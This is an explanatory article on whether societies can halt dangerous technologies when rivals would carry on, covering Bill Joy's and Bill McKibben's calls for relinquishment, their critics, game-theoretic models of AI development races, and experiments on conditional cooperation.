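# Halting dangerous technologies when rivals would carry on

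## The calls to stop and the objection from rivals

Relinquishment is the decision not to develop a technology, or not to pursue the knowledge behind it, because it is too dangerous. The term entered public debate in April 2000, when Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, called for limits on genetic engineering, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of single atoms and molecules) and robotics, by which he mainly meant intelligent machines. Three years later the environmental writer Bill McKibben made a similar call for different reasons. Critics reply that a few countries or companies cannot halt a technology, because rivals will carry on and take the lead.

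That reply is the objection from rivals. People usually state it in one sentence, but it contains several claims about how states, firms and scientists behave, and some could be true while others are false.

### What Joy asked for

Joy was an unlikely person to make such a plea. He had written much of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system and helped design several microprocessors, and he insisted that he was no Luddite. He said his unease began in the autumn of 1998, when he met the inventor Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar and left with part of Kurzweil's forthcoming book on the merger of humans with machines.

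Joy (2000), in the *Wired* essay *Why the future doesn't need us*, grouped genetics, nanotechnology and robotics as GNR. He expected computers by 2030 to be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of his day. He thought that might be enough to build an intelligent robot, and that it was a small step from there to robots that make evolved copies of themselves. He feared that genetic engineering could lead to an artificial plague, released by an army, by terrorists or by accident. He also feared that nanotechnology could produce what its enthusiasts called "gray goo", a mass of tiny replicating machines that outcompete living things and reduce the biosphere to dust.

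These dangers all involve self-replication. Unlike a bomb, an engineered organism or a replicating machine can copy itself, so the harm may far exceed the scale of the original act. Joy added that building a nuclear weapon had required, at least for a time, raw materials that were practically unobtainable and information that governments guarded closely. He expected the new technologies to require neither rare materials nor large facilities, so that small groups or even individuals could cause mass destruction with knowledge alone. In Walker's *An Interview with Bill Joy*, from the same year, he explained that as biology and nanotechnology became computational sciences, the barrier to entry would fall and finally disappear. He worried less about megalomaniacs than about an ordinary business venture with a disastrous outcome that nobody had foreseen.

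Joy wants the technologies relinquished because wide access makes them more dangerous. But wide access also increases the number of parties who would have to hold back, which is one of the best reasons to doubt that relinquishment could work.

Joy considered the alternatives and rejected them. Leaving the Earth would abandon most people, and the danger might follow those who left. He thought defensive shields were either unachievable or dangerous in themselves. The nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler had proposed a kind of immune system for the biosphere, and Joy replied that nothing could stop it from attacking the biosphere itself. He told Walker that a defence against engineered viruses would have to stop every one, known and unknown. That left relinquishment, which he defined as limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of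 knowledge. He did not list experiments or products that should end. He welcomed some genetic engineering, such as rice with added vitamin A, and thought people would have to agree on what they wanted before they could know what to give up.

Joy was more specific than his critics usually allowed about verification, or how parties could check that others were keeping an agreement. As a rule of thumb, he held that the harder it is to tell forbidden work from legitimate work, the harder it is to verify that the forbidden work has stopped. He considered the situation in 1945 comparatively simple because military and civilian uses of nuclear technology were reasonably separable, and inspectors could detect tests and measure radioactivity. The uses of GNR technologies were harder to separate, and companies rather than government laboratories were developing them. He proposed inspections like those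 for biological weapons but on an unprecedented scale, covering computer networks as well as physical sites, with new protections for intellectual property so that firms could tolerate the openness. Scientists and engineers would also adopt a strong code of conduct, modelled on the Hippocratic oath, and report violations even at great personal sacrifice. Joy expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy and called the problem difficult "but not an unsolvable one".

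### Where McKibben drew the line

McKibben's *Enough: Staying Human in an Engineered Age* (2003) covers the same three technologies, but he worried mainly about what would happen if they worked, rather than about catastrophe. According to *Germline Warfare*, a sympathetic review in The Nation, he believed that people find meaning in confronting limits, including mortality, and feared that overcoming those limits with technology would take that meaning away.

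McKibben was most exact about genetics. In a 2003 Salon interview, *Human beings, as currently constituted, are good enough*, he accepted, within proper bounds, somatic gene therapy, which treats a living person without changing what their children inherit. He thought people should say "enough" before germline engineering, which alters an embryo so that every later generation inherits the change. Parents at risk of passing on a truly tragic disease such as cystic fibrosis could screen embryos instead, he said. Asked about altering an embryo to prevent diabetes, he rejected the idea because he considered engineering against problems that may someday develop the steepest of slippery slopes.

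McKibben's reasons were partly about identity, because he thought a child whose parents had chosen her temperament would never know which parts of her were her own. He also worried about competition within families and between classes. In Beardsley's *Author Bill McKibben*, a Voice of America interview from the same year, he imagined parents who buy an upgrade for their first child and, five years later, a better one for their second, leaving the elder as obsolete as old software.

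McKibben argued that societies can, in practice, refuse a technology they are able to build. He told Beardsley that the ability to decline is one of the things that set humans apart from other animals, and he noted that most European countries had already banned germline engineering. He expected the United States to legislate eventually, after a long public argument like the one before the Voting Rights Act. He also thought the timing was favorable, because dealing with climate change requires rebuilding an economy that already depends on fossil fuels, whereas nobody had yet engineered a human germline. *Enough* also cites older cases, including Ming China's abandonment of ocean voyages, Tokugawa Japan's rejection of guns and the Amish practice of adopting technology selectively.

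Some scientists closer to the work shared part of this view. The Nation reports that Eric Lander, whose team decoded the largest portion of the human genome, proposed an absolute ban on germline gene therapy in 2000. He was not sure that it should never be allowed, but he wanted those who wished to proceed to have to persuade society to repeal the ban first.

### The first replies

Although known as an optimist, Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, thought the dangers Joy described were real, and in public debates he often defended Joy's scenarios against people who called them impossible. But he rejected Joy's remedy of abandoning whole fields. He argued that this would mean telling millions of cancer patients that their treatments were cancelled, and that in a competitive world it would be "economic suicide" for individuals, companies and nations. He also thought a government could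 not simply close nanotechnology down, because it results from a trend towards miniaturisation throughout industry, and many separate projects with different goals contribute to it.

He then argued that a broad ban would drive the work underground, beyond the reach of ethics or regulation, and leave terrorists and other irresponsible people with a monopoly on deadly expertise. He later added in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that only a worldwide totalitarian system could stop progress in all these fields. The futurist Jamais Cascio denied that technological change is inevitable, but he argued in IEET's *Open the Future* that attempts to control powerful technologies had repeatedly pushed them into the hands of secretive agencies and global corporations.

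Kurzweil gave no example of work going underground in this way and did not say how fast it would advance there. If open markets and the prospect of enormous profits drive a technology forward, underground work that has neither ought to advance more slowly. A ban might then leave the remaining work in worse hands but still delay the technology, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how much the work slows.

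Kurzweil proposed "fine-grained" relinquishment instead. He endorsed a guideline from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had founded, that nanotechnologists should forgo physical devices able to replicate in a natural environment. He also suggested banning replicators that carry their own instructions. In the "broadcast architecture" designed by the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle, each device would instead have to fetch its instructions from a secure central server, which could withhold them. Kurzweil expected regulators, police surveillance and technical countermeasures to deal with the remaining dangers. He took some comfort from computer viruses, whose damage he put at well under 0.1 per cent of the benefit that people get from computers and networks. He concluded that he and Joy disagreed only about how fine-grained relinquishment should be.

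The objection from rivals still applies to a narrow prohibition, since an unscrupulous laboratory can ignore it. But the temptation to do so is weaker when a safer design gives nearly the same benefit, because a developer then gains little by breaking the rule, and those who follow it don't give up much.

Max More, a philosopher and a founder of the transhumanist Extropy Institute, made the objection from rivals most bluntly. In *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), he called relinquishment unworkable and unethical. He argued that six billion people, many of whom urgently needed what the technologies could offer, would never all agree to give them up. States had failed to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, which are terrifying and comparatively easy to detect, so he saw no prospect of restraining every company, government and hidden group. He thought coercion would turn a utopian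 fantasy into a dystopia. Even Kurzweil's narrow version would bind only the willing, because "less cautious or less benevolent developers" would refuse it. More wrote that unilateral relinquishment "means unilateral disarmament", and he concluded that partial relinquishment makes disaster more likely, because it disarms the responsible and leaves the power with the hateful and the ambitious.

From this he concluded that open societies should speed up, because only those with the most advanced knowledge could defend themselves. This assumes that being ahead makes defence possible, which Joy denied. If a defender must stop every attack, a lead in the underlying science may protect nobody, and rapid progress by the responsible will give others more to copy. The fact that rivals will continue is, by itself, at most a reason not to stop alone.

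### What Joy and McKibben said about rivals

Joy had anticipated the objection in part. He wrote that an arms race over the new technologies was "perhaps the greatest risk", because such a race is very hard to end once it has begun. He then contrasted his own time with the 1940s, when the physicists of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb, feared that Hitler would build one first. In 2000 no implacable enemy threatened the United States, and Joy thought that habit, desire, the economic system and a competitive need to know were driving the work instead. This answers the objection about military rivals at that time but not about commercial ones, as he more or less conceded when he described the financial incentives and competitive pressures of global capitalism.

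His better answer is in a passage on biological weapons, which the United States renounced in 1969 without waiting for anyone else. On Joy's account, the reasoning was that these weapons would take an enormous effort to create, but others could then copy them easily and they could reach rogue states or terrorists. A country that developed them first would therefore be helping to arm its enemies. If the leader's expensive research makes a weapon cheap for followers, then stopping that research makes a difference even when rivals carry on. This reasoning is sound as far as it goes, though how well the history supports it is a separate question. Neither Kurzweil nor More addressed it in his reply.

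Joy also looked to international agreements, though he acknowledged that earlier attempts had failed. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan to the United Nations, based on an earlier scheme to place nuclear weapons work under an international agency. Nations never adopted it, and Joy blamed American politics and distrust on both sides for the failure of this and similar efforts. He hoped that the 1972 and 1993 treaties against biological and chemical weapons could start a habit of relinquishment. He did not explain what a country should do if another refuses.

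McKibben said less about this objection. In his 2003 interviews he came closest to an answer when he pointed to the European bans, and he admitted he did not know whether people would resist technologies so attractive at first sight. The bans are evidence that states can prohibit something without waiting for everyone else to do so, but they don't show what those states would do if a competitor went ahead and seemed to profit. In *Posthuman Enough?*, an admiring review of the book, Norgaard (2004) added the worry that nations could find themselves in a race that none of them would choose if they could regulate globally, and that all would feel threatened if one began to breed exceptionally clever people or fearless soldiers. He thought a global agreement was necessary and expected it to be even harder to reach than agreement within the United States.

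Norgaard was also answering Lee Silver, a Princeton biologist who had predicted that wealthy parents would buy genetic enhancements whatever the public decided, and that enforcing any limit would be draconian or impossible. Norgaard replied that murder is easy to commit too, yet laws and social disapproval keep it within bounds. The comparison works well for McKibben's fears, because the harm of enhancement dividing society into classes grows with the number of people who use it, so a law that stops most of them removes most of the harm. It works badly for Joy's, because such a law may leave most of the danger in place if a single release of a replicating organism is enough for catastrophe. Norgaard himself noticed a further difficulty, that a clinic illegally enhancing embryos would look identical to the thousands of small laboratories legally correcting their defects, which is another form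 of Joy's rule of thumb.

### Kinds of restraint

In much of this early dispute, the participants were arguing about different kinds of stopping. More argued against one country disarming alone. Joy mostly wanted all of humanity to agree to stop, though the example he admired most was of one country acting first.

Restraint is unilateral when a party stops or slows without waiting for its rivals, as the United States did with biological weapons in 1969. It is conditional when a party stops or slows only if, or only for as long as, named rivals do so too. For example, an AI company might promise to suspend the training of larger systems if its two closest competitors did the same. Restraint is mutual when all the rivals that matter hold back, whether by treaty or by tacit reciprocity. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 attempted this by treaty. A conditional offer can lead to mutual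 restraint, and the party that makes it need not fall behind if the others decline, so More's charge of unilateral disarmament does not apply to it.

The proposed restraints also differ in length and severity. A halt has no end date, like Lander's proposed ban, which would stand until society chose to repeal it. A pause is meant to end, as when a laboratory suspends a line of experiments for six months while it writes safety rules. A pause that a group or government declares on a defined kind of work, whether voluntary or legal, is usually called a moratorium. Pacing slows development without stopping it, as when a company starts work on each new system only after it has finished testing the last one. A rival can gain less from a shorter and milder restraint, so a strong argument against a permanent halt by one country may be a weak argument against a six-month pause by several.

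### The objection in four premises

With these distinctions in hand, the objection from rivals can take the following form.

1. At least one capable rival will pursue any technology that is feasible and advantageous.
2. Restraint by some parties therefore does not remove the danger.
3. Those who stop lose power or wealth to those who do not.
4. No arrangement can bind the rivals.

If premises 1 and 2 hold, restraint is futile. If premise 3 also holds, restraint puts whoever practises it at a disadvantage, and in More's version it endangers everyone, because the power passes to worse people. Premise 4 rules out Joy's preferred solution, which was for everybody to stop together.

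The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave premise 1 its strongest form. His technological completion conjecture, stated in *The Future of Humanity* (2009), holds that if scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease, humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. The conjecture does not apply if humanity goes extinct, civilisation collapses or research ends permanently. It does rule out what Joy wanted, a world in which science continues but people never develop certain capabilities.

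The conjecture is bolder than premise 1 in covering every important capability, but weaker in not specifying when a capability will arrive or who will develop it. Bostrom accepted that funding decisions can speed up or delay a capability, and claimed only that it will arrive eventually if research in general continues. Someone who believes the conjecture can therefore support a ten-year pause without contradiction. The practical objection to a pause depends instead on a rival who is both willing to carry on and close behind. Bostrom also acknowledged that the conjecture could be false, for instance if research in general continued but people never developed some technology they could have developed. A few decades of restraint cannot establish this, because the technology might still be developed later.

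In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom observed that people apply the objection from rivals inconsistently. When a government proposes to cut research for safety's sake, critics say the cut is futile because others will do the work anyway. Almost nobody makes this argument when a government proposes to spend more, although the extra money would be equally futile if the work will happen anyway. The asymmetry suggests that people believe one country's choices affect the pace of a technology. Bostrom advised using that influence to change the order in which technologies arrive, by slowing dangerous ones and speeding up those that protect against them.

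The four premises can fail separately, with different consequences. If premise 1 is false in a given case because the rivals also judge the technology useless or repellent, a country can stop alone and lose nothing to them. The most direct evidence on this is the historical record of what other states, laboratories and firms did after one of them gave something up. Statements of intention by governments and the public are weaker evidence, because people do not always do what they say they would. Laboratory experiments can show how often players reciprocate a rival's restraint when they could exploit it.

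Premise 2 can be false even if premise 1 is true. Its "therefore" rests on an unstated assumption that the danger is the same whoever develops the technology and whenever they do it. If rivals depend on copying the leader, a pause by the leader slows them down too. If they are years behind, the leader gains time to make the technology safer. It therefore matters how many months ahead the leader is and how quickly advances spread through publication, hiring, purchase and theft. Formal models also help, since some calculate how the risk of an accident changes with the gap between competitors.

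The truth of premise 3, that those who stop lose by it, depends mainly on the winner's advantage, which is how much better off the first to succeed is than the runner-up. A short delay can be ruinous if the winner takes everything, but a company that can sell much the same product a year later loses a year's profit. Game theory can show how the incentives change between these extremes, and the experience of companies that held a product back shows which extreme real markets resemble. When Kurzweil spoke of economic suicide, he assumed that the winner takes everything and offered no evidence for it.

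Premise 4 is independent of the others. Even if every rival wants the technology and would lose by stopping alone, they may be able to stop together if each can check on the rest. The spread of nuclear weapons led More to infer that they cannot. But that is one case, and the relevant evidence is the whole record of arms control and other treaties, including how they dealt with states that did not join at first. For technologies that no treaty yet covers, the evidence is indirect and consists mostly of proposals. One can test these against Joy's rule of thumb by asking how easily an inspector could tell forbidden work from permitted work.

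## What game theory says about stopping first

The objection that rivals would carry on is partly a claim that a state or firm does better by carrying on, whatever its rivals do. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers a way to check this. Game theorists write down how each side ranks the possible outcomes, then work out what a rational player would do.

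### Two games that look alike

The game behind the objection is the prisoner's dilemma, which the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised in 1950 at RAND, an American research institute. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, credit its name to a third mathematician, Albert Tucker. In Tucker's story, the police question two suspects separately. Each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both would do better if both kept silent than if both betrayed.

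The prisoner's dilemma describes two states developing the same dangerous technology if "pause" replaces silence and "race" replaces betrayal. The numbers below rank the outcomes for state A from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). State B's ranking is the same with the roles reversed.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3 | 1 |
| **A races** | 4 | 2 |

A does better by racing whether B pauses (4 instead of 3) or races (2 instead of 1), so racing is A's dominant strategy. The same is true for B, so both race and get 2, when both could have had 3 by pausing. Promises to pause don't help, because each side would break its promise even if it were certain that the other would keep its own.

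In an assurance game, which some writers call a stag hunt or a trust dilemma, the two numbers in the first column change places.

| Assurance game | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 4 | 1 |
| **A races** | 3 | 2 |

Now A races only if it expects B to race. Mutual pausing and mutual racing are both Nash equilibria, meaning neither side can gain by changing course alone. A has no wish to cheat a rival that pauses, but it fears pausing alone.

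Premise 3 of the objection, that those who stop lose to those who do not, fits both games, because in each the worst outcome for a state is to stop while its rival races. Premise 1, that a rival "will do it anyway", assumes the rival would race even if everyone else stopped. For a rational rival, that is true in the prisoner's dilemma but false in the assurance game. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, finds the same assumption in the common argument that if we don't build it, they will.

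The difference also affects premise 4. An agreement in a prisoner's dilemma will last only if the penalties are large enough to change what the parties want. In an assurance game, the parties already want to keep the agreement as long as the others do, so they need only enough evidence that the others are keeping it.

### A worked example

The same situation can be either game, depending on how bad a catastrophe would be. In an example with invented numbers, two equally capable states each decide whether to race or pause. Winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 0. A state that races against a pausing rival is sure to win unless there is a catastrophe, and if both make the same choice, they have equal chances of winning. Each state that races creates a separate 15 per cent chance of a catastrophe, which would do C worth of harm to each state.

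C measures how much worse catastrophe is than losing, in units of the gap between losing and winning. If C is 2, catastrophe is twice as far below losing as winning is above it. A government that considers losing almost as bad as catastrophe has a C close to zero, while one that considers losing almost as good as winning has a very large C.

If both pause, each gets 0.5, an even chance of a safe win later. A state that races alone gets 0.85 − 0.15C, and its pausing rival gets −0.15C. If both race, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 0.85 × 0.85, or 72.25 per cent. Each state has half that chance of winning, so each gets 0.36125 − 0.2775C. The table shows A's payoff for three values of C.

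| | C = 1 | C = 2.5 | C = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A races, B pauses | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| A pauses, B races | −0.15 | −0.38 | −0.60 |
| Both race | 0.08 | −0.33 | −0.75 |

Racing is the better choice against a rival that pauses if 0.85 − 0.15C is more than 0.5, so if C is below about 2.33. It is the better choice against a rival that races if C is below about 2.83. When C is below 2.33, racing is dominant and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Between 2.33 and 2.83, the best reply is to do what the rival does, which makes it an assurance game. Above 2.83, pausing is the best reply even to a rival that races.

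A state that stops alone gives up a 36 per cent chance of a safe win but cuts the chance of catastrophe from about 28 per cent to 15 per cent. Premise 2 of the objection is correct that restraint by one side does not remove the danger, but here it removes nearly half of it. If the catastrophe is bad enough, that reduction is reason enough to stop, even though the rival wins.

Between the two thresholds, the choice depends on trust. When C is 2.4, a state should pause only if it is at least 85 per cent sure that its rival will too. When C is 2.7, 24 per cent is enough.

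The thresholds depend on the assumed risk, rising to 9 and 9.5 if each racer brings a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe instead of 15. In this example they are always 0.5 apart, because the second racer adds almost as much danger as the first. A state that fears catastrophe enough to want a mutual pause is therefore close to wanting to pause alone. Published models make other assumptions about how much danger a second racer adds, so their results differ.

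### How much danger a second racer adds

In a model by Abraham and colleagues at RAND, two countries each choose between a baseline and an accelerated path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can substitute for human thought in most or all economic and military tasks. Accelerating makes a country more likely to be first. The model assumes that it also reduces both countries' payoffs by a fixed amount, which is the same whether one of them accelerates or both do.

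The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the winner's advantage, multiplied by the extra chance of coming first, exceeds the shared cost. Suppose that accelerating against a slower rival raises a country's chance of coming first from 50 to 75 per cent. Accelerating is then the dominant strategy if the winner's advantage is more than four times the cost. If the advantage is smaller, the countries are in an assurance game. Stopping alone is never the best reply to a racing rival, however terrible the catastrophe, because the rival has already created all of the danger. This result follows from the assumption that the cost is the same whether one country races or both, and the RAND team acknowledge that strategies would change if a second racer made catastrophe more likely.

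In a repeated version of the model, the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. Players in many repeated games cooperate because they fear later retaliation, provided that they don't know which round will be the last. Here, a country can threaten to accelerate permanently if its rival accelerates even once. The threat works best when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and the countries benefit more in the meantime from steady progress than from racing each other. As AGI comes to seem imminent, there is less time left to punish a rival for accelerating, so restraint weakens just as accelerating becomes most likely to win the race.

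Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks, is an assurance game. In such a game, each country would rather not race if it believed that the other would not. They assume, as advocates of racing do, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival. If so, a state has to survive three dangers to win. A rival that is about to lose has reason to attack the project before it is finished. A machine able to defeat any army would also threaten its own makers if they lost control of it, and the few people in command of it could use it to overthrow their own country's constitution.

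They illustrate this with a table of payoffs. On the only reading that fits their text, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state should then hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do so is greater than one in nine. From such cases they infer that verification could be far from perfect and still be enough, because a state needs less confidence in its rival's restraint as the gap between the payoffs for mutual restraint and mutual racing widens.

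But the required confidence depends less on that gap than on what a state can expect from racing alone. If racing alone were worth 9.9 instead of 2, the gap would be the same, but a state would need to be 91 per cent sure that its rival would stop. Katzke and Futerman give a similar example, in which an American government puts its chance of losing control at 10 per cent and thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence if America does not. If it considers a Chinese success as bad as losing control, it will go ahead. By the same arithmetic, it would hold back only if it were more than 90 per cent sure that China would too, which is a demanding standard for inspectors to meet.

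The argument is therefore most persuasive to someone who thinks that even a lone racer faces grave danger. A government that trusts its engineers to control the machine, and trusts itself to use the power well, may still prefer winning alone to a mutual pause. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses a series of game models to reach a similar but more cautious conclusion, that adding cumulative existential and systemic risks could create conditions for cooperation.

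### When the leader pauses and the follower races

The two sides are equals in the models discussed so far. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a model in which one side can be ahead. The paper is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed. It was written by philosophers at KU Leuven and elsewhere, together with members of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

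Their model has four parameters: the capability gap between the two states, the winner's advantage, the harm from uncontrolled superintelligence, and technological uncertainty. A state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of causing catastrophe, a figure they chose after consulting surveys of researchers. Pausing removes that chance but slows the state down. Only the winner's safety matters, because the race ends when one state succeeds.

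The game has four possible outcomes, depending on the parameters. In "Safe Harmony", both states pause. In "Preemption", both race because each fears a rival's victory more than catastrophe. "Trust" is the assurance game, in which each state pauses only if it expects the other to. In "Subversion", the leader pauses and the follower races.

For two equal states in a winner-takes-all race with low uncertainty, their formulas give an assurance game whenever the cost of catastrophe is between about 1.6 and 8.9, in the same units as C above, a far wider range than in the worked example. If one state pauses alone, its rival will probably win, and the chance of catastrophe falls only from 15 per cent to about 12. A state therefore has much less reason to stop alone, but gains just as much as before from a mutual pause.

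The range depends on the other parameters. If the winner's advantage falls from 1 to 0.7, the thresholds drop to about 0.8 and 5.9. If uncertainty doubles, they drop to 0.8 and 2.2. Roussel and colleagues describe uncertainty as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas somebody always wins, so the parameter works more like the role of luck in deciding who wins. A state gains less from cutting corners when luck matters more.

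People who fear stopping first worry about subversion, in which the leader is far enough ahead to be careful but the follower races. If the lead is worth slightly more than the speed the follower gains by racing (0.2 against 0.15 on the model's scale), and the harm from a catastrophe is set between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader does best to pause and the follower does best to race. The leader's chance of winning then falls from 88 per cent to 62. But even though the follower exploits the pause, the chance of catastrophe also falls, from 15 per cent to under 6, because the careful party will probably still win.

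In a September 2026 column for The New Indian Express, Aditya Sinha applied the model to a recent essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei had proposed that American companies slow down while export controls on chips held China back, and Sinha called the essay a "Subversion document". He pointed out that in the model, Subversion ends when the follower comes to fear catastrophe more, not when its chip supply falls. This follows from the model's formulas, in which a wider lead even makes the follower slightly keener to race. But a wider lead also makes the follower's racing less dangerous. If the lead in the example doubles, a racing follower wins only about 8 per cent of the time, and the chance of catastrophe falls to about 1 per cent.

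All this depends on an unusual meaning of "pause". In this model, a state that pauses can still win the race, so it is more like a developer that has slowed down to work safely than one that has stopped. A leader that stopped would keep its advantage only until the follower caught up.

### More rivals, and more knowledge of them

*Racing to the Precipice*, an earlier paper by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), models a race among any number of teams. Each team gets a random level of capability, then chooses how careful to be, from no precautions to complete safety. A team's score is its capability minus its precautions, and the highest score wins. The more precautions the winner has taken, the more likely its AI is to work safely. Another parameter, enmity, measures how much a team minds losing. At maximum enmity, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

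The table gives the chance of disaster that their formulas imply when enmity is at its maximum and teams' capabilities can differ by up to twice the gain from dropping all precautions.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger. This counts against premise 2, because a team that withdraws makes the race safer even if nobody follows it. In the first row, going from five teams to four lowers the chance of disaster from 60 to 50 per cent. An exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. Extra teams then reduce the danger, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

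Armstrong and his co-authors were more surprised by the effect of information. When every team's capability is public, the leader takes only as many precautions as its lead allows, and drops most of them if the second team is close behind. A team that doesn't know any team's capability, including its own, has to choose its precautions for the average case. It is always safest when no team has this information. But they found that when enmity is low and capability matters little, making every team's capability public can be safer than each team knowing only its own.

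In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager studied how uncertainty about rivals' differing capabilities affects investment in safety. The RAND team cite the paper among those on how changes in what rivals know can promote cooperation.

The danger of publicity about capabilities in Armstrong's model may not extend to verification, because his teams choose only once and cannot react to each other. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that watch each other over time. Both push the technology forward at the same speed until they stop for good, and the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits rises as the frontier advances. Beyond a certain level of risk, a firm would not want to continue even if its rival had stopped. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, a firm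 that stops at that point can expect its rival to stop in response, so it loses little by stopping first.

The result weakens when each firm is slow to learn what the other has done. If the delay is long, both may race until disaster strikes. With shorter delays they eventually stop, but each prefers to stop second and waits for confirmation that the other has stopped. If each firm thinks it likely enough that the other is a reckless type that never stops, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even when both are rational. Better monitoring can backfire at middling levels of trust, because each firm then loses less by waiting for the other to stop first.

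A firm or state has more reason to hurry if it learns that its rival is close behind, but it can safely stop if it learns that the rival has stopped. Inspectors may have trouble confirming that a rival has stopped without also revealing something about how close behind it is.

### How far the assumptions hold

Most of these models have two players and treat each as a single decision-maker. Real states contain companies, ministries and parties that want different things, and Roussel and his co-authors note that an American government also plays a four-year electoral game that may reward the wrong choice. Extra players also make it harder to be confident that everyone will stop. If a firm is 90 per cent sure that each of five rivals will stop, and their decisions are independent, it can be only 59 per cent sure that all five will. Some agreements may work without full participation, and researchers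 study that possibility with models of which states would join a treaty.

Firms also have more options than racing or pausing. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) offers a second model, in which two firms can choose any speed and change it at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and disaster becomes possible only when the more advanced firm gets ahead of it. When the risk is low, the firms race. At intermediate risk, either racing or keeping pace with safety research can be an equilibrium, and at high risk only keeping pace can. The firms in this model lose only their own future profits in a disaster, so restraint can be in their interest even if they don't care about the public.

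Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy is a form of restraint that the simpler games cannot represent. The leader advances a chosen distance beyond what safety research can handle, then waits until either the research or its rival catches up. It may lose its lead but never has to fall behind, because it can start again when the rival draws level. But the leader must know how far its rival has advanced, and Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing becomes harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a time, since a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before anyone responds.

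In these models, every case for restraint depends on a catastrophe that would harm the racer too. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) observe that earlier arms races also carried the risks of being overtaken and of starting a war, but that the risk of humanity losing control is new. A weapon that harms only its targets gives its owner no such reason to stop, and the prisoner's dilemma may describe it well. Joy's self-replicating organisms fit the assumption of shared harm because they would spread across borders. McKibben's fears about genetic enhancement fit it poorly, because a government that sees no harm in enhanced children has, in effect, a C of zero and will race whatever anyone else does.

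Governments act on their own estimates of the danger, which may be wrong and may differ from their rivals' estimates. In most of the models, both sides have the same estimate. Suppose instead that in the worked example state A puts C at 4 and state B puts it at 1. A will pause and B will race, although both are rational and neither has broken a promise. Better inspection would change nothing, since A already knows that B is racing. To change B's choice, A would have to persuade B that the danger is greater than B thinks, or reduce what B gains from racing.

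Sinha objected that a large enough harm can justify any pause, and that its size "is asserted by the party seeking the pause". The criticism is fair, but it applies equally to the winner's advantage, since the people who assert its size usually want to race. Sinha noted that President Trump's claim that whoever wins AI wins sets this advantage to its maximum, which leaves the least room for agreement. A government can use a model to work out which beliefs would make restraint rational, but not to find out whether those beliefs are true or whether its rivals share them.

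## Experiments on cooperation and simulated races

In a prisoner's dilemma, a rational and selfish player carries on even if its rival has stopped. Real people may behave differently, so economists and psychologists have had volunteers play games with this structure, usually for small sums of money, and counted how many take advantage of another player's restraint.

### Who exploits restraint

Many of these experiments use a public-goods game, which is a prisoner's dilemma for several players. Each player gets some money and can keep it or put it into a common fund that benefits everyone. Players get back less than they put in from their own contributions, but the group gains. Contributing is like holding back in a race, and keeping the money is like carrying on.

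*Are people conditionally cooperative?* (Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr, 2001) reports a public goods game played by 44 first-year students at the University of Zurich, in groups of four. Each student had 20 tokens, and every token put into a shared fund paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four members. A student who contributed a token therefore lost 0.6 tokens, while the other three gained 1.2 between them. The students earned about $21 on average. They played only once, so nobody could profit by building a reputation.

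Each student chose an ordinary contribution and also filled in a table showing how much they would give for every possible average contribution by the other three, from 0 to 20. A die roll then picked one member of each group whose table would count. The tables thus showed, with real money at stake, what each student would do if they knew the others had given little. A purely selfish player would enter zero in every row.

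Thirteen of the 44 students, about 30 per cent, did exactly that. Half were conditional cooperators, who gave more when the others gave more. Six matched the others closely up to about 10 tokens and then gave less as the others gave more, and three fitted none of these patterns. The prediction that a rival will exploit restraint was therefore right for about three students in ten and at least partly wrong for most of the rest.

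But only four of the 22 conditional cooperators always matched the others' average contribution exactly, and only 12 per cent of the group's entries were above it. Fischbacher and colleagues expected cooperation to decline in repeated play, as each person gives slightly less than the others and the others respond in the same way. If everyone gave 80 per cent of what the others gave in the previous round, for example, contributions would fall to a third of their starting level after five rounds. Fischbacher and Gächter later concluded in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (2009) that this imperfect matching drives the decline seen in many experiments.

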